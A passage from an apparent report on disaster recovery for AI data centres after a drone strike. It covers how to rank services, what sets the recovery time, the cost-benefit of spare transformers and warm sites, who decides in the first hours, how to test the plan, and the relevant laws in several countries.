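Machines will be scarce after a strike, so the operator should rank commercial services by harm per MW. The training run loses more money each day than the free chatbot, but it also uses more than twice as many machines, so the chatbot comes first.

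The first four services need 50 MW, the amount the two clean halls can supply. But those halls take two to six weeks to restart, none of the four services can wait more than a day, and spare parts would not shorten the restart enough.

### Finding the critical path

The operator then lists the damage it might suffer and works out what would hold up each recovery.

| Damage | What sets the return date | What would shorten the wait |
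|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant destroyed | New chillers, 5–10 months | Rented cooling, spare pumps |
| All three transformers destroyed | New transformers, 12–30 months | A spare, rented generators |
| Soot in every hall, building sound | Cleaning, then racks to replace ruined ones, 6–12 months | A cleaning crew on retainer, an option on new racks |
| One hall burned, one sooty, two transformers lost | A transformer for 75 MW, the building for 100 MW | A spare transformer, an alternate site |
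| Storage destroyed | Nothing can bring back the only copy | A copy in another city |
| Nobody can enter the site | Permission and safety | An alternate site |

Most of these preparations help in more than one scenario, which is a reason to buy them before anything that helps in only one. Copies of the data come before any hardware, because they are cheap and nobody can make them after the damage.

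For everything else, the operator can compare how much computing each purchase saves with what it costs to hold, which extends the decision rule for reserves to the whole plan. The ranges below are for the strike that burns one hall and run from the quick recovery to the slow one.

| Measure | Yearly cost | MW-months saved per strike | MW-months per $1 million of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare transformer | $0.9 million | 190–400 | 210–440 |
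| Cleaning crew on retainer | $0.2 million | 0–75 | 0–375 |
| Option on nine racks | $1.6 million | 8–15 | 5–9 |
| Warm alternate site, 25 MW | $75 million | 240–525 | 3–7 |

The order of purchases matters because each purchase changes the critical path. Without a spare transformer, a cleaning crew would save hardware but no computing time, because the site couldn't power the extra racks. Once the spare is in place, ruined racks are the next limit on recovery. If soot has ruined 30% of the racks in the affected hall, 7.5 MW stays offline until replacements arrive. Prompt drying might cut that to 1.25 MW, or nine racks, which the option would cover.

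The option is poor value by comparison. At the lower income estimate, it saves $5 million to $10 million per strike, so the operator would have to expect to use it at least once every three to six years to justify its cost.

### Four plans for the example site

The next table shows the IT load, in MW, that the operator could run under four plans. Where there are two figures, the lower one is for the slow recovery. "Contracts" means the cleaning crew and the option on nine racks.

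| Plan | 1 week | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 0–50 | 57 | 57 | $0 |
| Spare transformer | 0 | 0–50 | 68–74 | 68–75 | $0.9 million |
| Spare transformer and contracts | 0 | 0–50 | 75 | 75 | $2.7 million |
| Spare transformer, contracts and warm site | 5 | 5–55 | 80 | 80–100 | $78 million |

The range is widest at one month, when the damaged site is running either nothing or half its load. Nothing in these plans affects that result, which depends on how soon engineers can make the site safe.

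The warm site starts with a fifth of its machines. Its 5 MW could run the emergency-call system and the logins, with 3 MW left for business customers. If those customers all moved to a smaller model that needs a quarter of the computing, 3 MW would be enough to answer 40% of their requests. The racks the operator has to buy for the burned hall can go to the warm site first and start work after 8 to 15 months, instead of waiting 16 to 33 months for the building.

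Whether the warm site is worth $75 million a year depends heavily on how long rebuilding takes. In the quick recovery, at the lower income estimate, it saves about $160 million and breaks even if the chance of needing it is 47% a year. In the slow recovery, the saving rises to about $350 million and the break-even chance falls to 22%, or to 14% at the higher income estimate. All of these results slightly overstate the warm site's value because they leave out the cost of buying the racks sooner.

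If the real chance of such a strike is 20% a year, the warm site loses $43 million a year on the most pessimistic of these assumptions and gains $30 million on the most optimistic. The spare transformer gains at least $24 million a year on either assumption. An operator can therefore buy the transformer without resolving the disagreement about rebuilding times, but should get a builder's estimate before committing to a warm site.

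The company may not need a dedicated site if it can interrupt experiments at its other data centres. A company with only one site could rent 2 MW elsewhere for the emergency-call system and the logins, at around $25 million a year by the market rent used earlier, and accept that everything else would be down for weeks. Leaving the search until after a strike would be risky, since the American Security Project puts the share of data centre space available at about 1%.

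### Who decides in the first 72 hours

Swanson and colleagues want one person to have the authority to activate the plan, with a named successor. That prevents two managers from giving conflicting orders, but a drone may strike at night when both the authorised person and the successor are asleep. The operator could let the duty manager take any step that is urgent and easy to reverse, and leave expensive decisions to executives.

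| Time after the strike | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Evacuate; shut down fans and servers in smoky halls; move the emergency-call system and logins | Duty manager |
| 1–6 hours | Activate the plan; stop experiments at other sites; call the cleaning crew | Named executive or successor |
| 6–24 hours | Tell customers to copy their data out; send regulators a first warning | Executive, with legal and communications staff |
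| 24–72 hours | Order equipment; request a priority rating; decide whether to treat the site as lost | Executive, with engineers and buyers |

The operator stops the lowest-ranked work first. At other sites, it interrupts experiments, then training, and only then slows the free chatbot. It should write this order down in advance and give someone the power to enforce it.

The hardest decision is whether to wait for more information. Swanson and colleagues suggest activating a plan when the outage looks likely to outlast the recovery time objective. But early estimates are unreliable, as Amazon's customers found when "multiple hours" became months. A safer rule is to start moving a service whenever nobody can promise to restore it within its objective. If the outage ends sooner than expected, the operator has wasted some effort but can move the service back.

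The same reasoning applies to ordering a transformer. Without a spare, each day's wait costs about $390,000, so delaying the order by two days to finish a survey could cost more than losing a $600,000 deposit. If a spare is available, the new order only replaces the spare and can wait for the survey.

Some of the people in the plan may be injured, cut off or looking after their families. Swanson and colleagues recommend training staff from another region as an alternate team. They also want everyone to know their role well enough to manage without the written plan for the first few hours.

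### What to keep away from the site

A transformer maker needs the voltages, the ratings and the layout of the connections before it can start. If the only drawings were in the burned building, engineers would have to measure the wreckage or look for an old supplier's files. An operator should keep at least the following in another city:

- drawings of the electrical system, cooling pipes and cable routes
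- network maps, device configurations, firmware and software licences
- encryption keys and emergency passwords, in a separate place from the data they unlock
- names and out-of-hours numbers for suppliers, hauliers, cleaners and insurers, with copies of the contracts
- an equipment list with serial numbers and recent photographs, for the insurance claim
- the plan itself, on paper as well as on a computer that doesn't use the company's own login system

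BCG adds that monitoring and even internal messaging often depend on the region that has failed. Staff therefore need another way to talk, such as an outside messaging service they have already joined.

The drawings would also help an attacker, since they show where the transformers are and which pipe serves which hall. Operators should encrypt them, keep few copies and record who has one. For the same reason, the version of the plan that most staff receive should omit the spare transformer's address.

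### Testing the plan

A **desk exercise** is the cheapest test. The people with roles in the plan sit in a room while a facilitator describes the emergency and adds complications, such as a duty manager who doesn't answer, a building sealed by the fire service, and a second drone that hits the substation. The exercise can reveal that nobody has authority to order a transformer, or that two managers both expect to use the same spare hall. It can't show whether the software works. Swanson and colleagues consider a desk exercise enough only for systems whose failure would do little harm.

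The recommended test for the most important systems is to **switch real work to the alternate site** and then back again. The operator might move 5% of users first, then a whole hall's load. It should keep the work there through the busiest hours of a day, because a switch at night may need only half the machines. A test that stopped all the work in a 25 MW hall for a day would cost about $550,000 at the lower income estimate, while a gradual move costs much less.

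Moving large workloads between sites can also disturb the electricity grid. Simonovich and Beato point out in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure* that when work leaves one data centre, demand can rise suddenly at another. They recommend planned periods on backup power so that the operator and the grid company can learn how the equipment behaves and practise communicating. An operator that plans to move tens of megawatts of demand should warn the grid company at each site.

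Engineers should test **restoring from backup** by starting with empty machines and using only what the company keeps off site, including the keys. Checking that the files exist is not enough. For a training run, they could load the latest copied checkpoint at the alternate site, run a few hundred steps and compare the results with the original. The test should also measure how long the copying takes, especially for large collections of training data.

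Yandex's one-site drills did not test **losing several sites at once**. A company with six data centres won't switch off three of them for a test, but it can make its scheduling software treat half the machines as missing for an hour while they stay powered on and ready to return. Engineers can then see which jobs the software drops and whether the remaining sites have room for the important ones. BCG recommends drills in which the management tools also fail, as they did in the UAE in March. Otherwise, staff may be practising with tools they won't have in a real outage.

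Suppliers should take part in the exercise too. The buyer can ring the cleaning firm at a weekend and ask how soon a crew could come and how many other data centres would be calling the firm at the same time. The haulier can confirm that its permits for moving the spare transformer are still valid and that no bridge on the route has a new weight limit.

### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules, but its main law on physical resilience, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, largely leaves data centres out. The directive requires providers of essential services to assess risks such as sabotage and terrorism, protect their sites and plan their recovery, including through alternative supply chains. Governments can name data centres as critical, but these duties don't apply to digital infrastructure because another law, NIS2, covers it. Governments can still impose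 stricter national rules.

NIS2 is mainly a cybersecurity law, but it also covers physical damage to computer systems. Cloud and data centre companies must have backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. A 2024 technical regulation requires them to keep backup copies far enough away to escape a disaster at the main site. It also requires at least partial redundancy of facilities, equipment and supplies. This comes closest to a duty to hold replacement hardware, but it sets no quantities. The example site's third transformer might meet this requirement even though it stands in the same yard as the other two.

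The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to test their continuity plans at least once a year. The detailed rules list physical attacks and the total loss of a data centre among the scenarios to consider. The duty falls on the bank or insurer, which may then demand evidence from its cloud provider, but the Act doesn't require anyone to store spare servers.

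| Rules | Do they cover physical destruction? | Do they require replacement hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Yes, but data centres are exempt from the main duties | No, only alternative supply chains |
| NIS2 and its technical regulation | Yes, as one of many hazards | Partial redundancy, with no quantities |
| EU financial-sector rules | Yes, including physical attacks | No, but banks need backup capacity |
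| UK critical infrastructure status | Yes, but the status itself creates no duty to prepare | No |
| US rules for federal cloud services | Yes, through general recovery planning | Redundancy to match recovery goals, with no set stock |

The UK government made data centres part of the country's critical national infrastructure in September 2024. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament, also describes the voluntary covenant that the government published in October 2026. Developers of "strategic" sites that meet its tests get help with faster grid connections. Security is one of the five headings in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), alongside electricity bills, local communities, the environment and jobs. A bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would go further by placing legal duties on larger data centres to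 manage risks and report incidents.

The US had no federal resilience standard for commercial AI data centres in June 2026, according to American Security Project. Cloud companies that serve federal agencies must keep enough redundancy to meet set recovery goals, but this requirement doesn't cover sites that serve only private customers. Data centres also aren't among the 16 designated critical sectors, so no single agency leads the response to an attack on a data centre. American Security Project wants the president to add them as a seventeenth sector. It also describes a bill in Congress, H.R. 5927, that would extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI infrastructure, which might make it easier for a damaged site to get a priority rating.

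Singapore moved faster, passing a law in October 2026 on the security, resilience and energy efficiency of major data centres. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences, and that fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore.

Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations that directly address destruction. Infox.ru's *В Минцифры согласовали рекомендации по защите дата-центров* (2026) describes a criterion that buildings should keep their computer halls, cooling and power equipment completely intact, though no building can guarantee this against a large enough weapon. RB.RU's *Минцифры утвердило рекомендации по защите ЦОДов от внешних угроз* (2026) lists backup copies among the main measures and reports that market participants expect prices to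 rise by about 10%. Neither article mentions spare equipment.

Even where no law applies, a court may ask whether an operator prepared reasonably. Jabbour expects ISO 22301 to become a more common reference point in such disputes. A company that follows the standard will at least have records of its risk assessments and exercises. But the standard governs how a company plans, not how much equipment it holds, so the operator of the example site could comply without owning a spare transformer.
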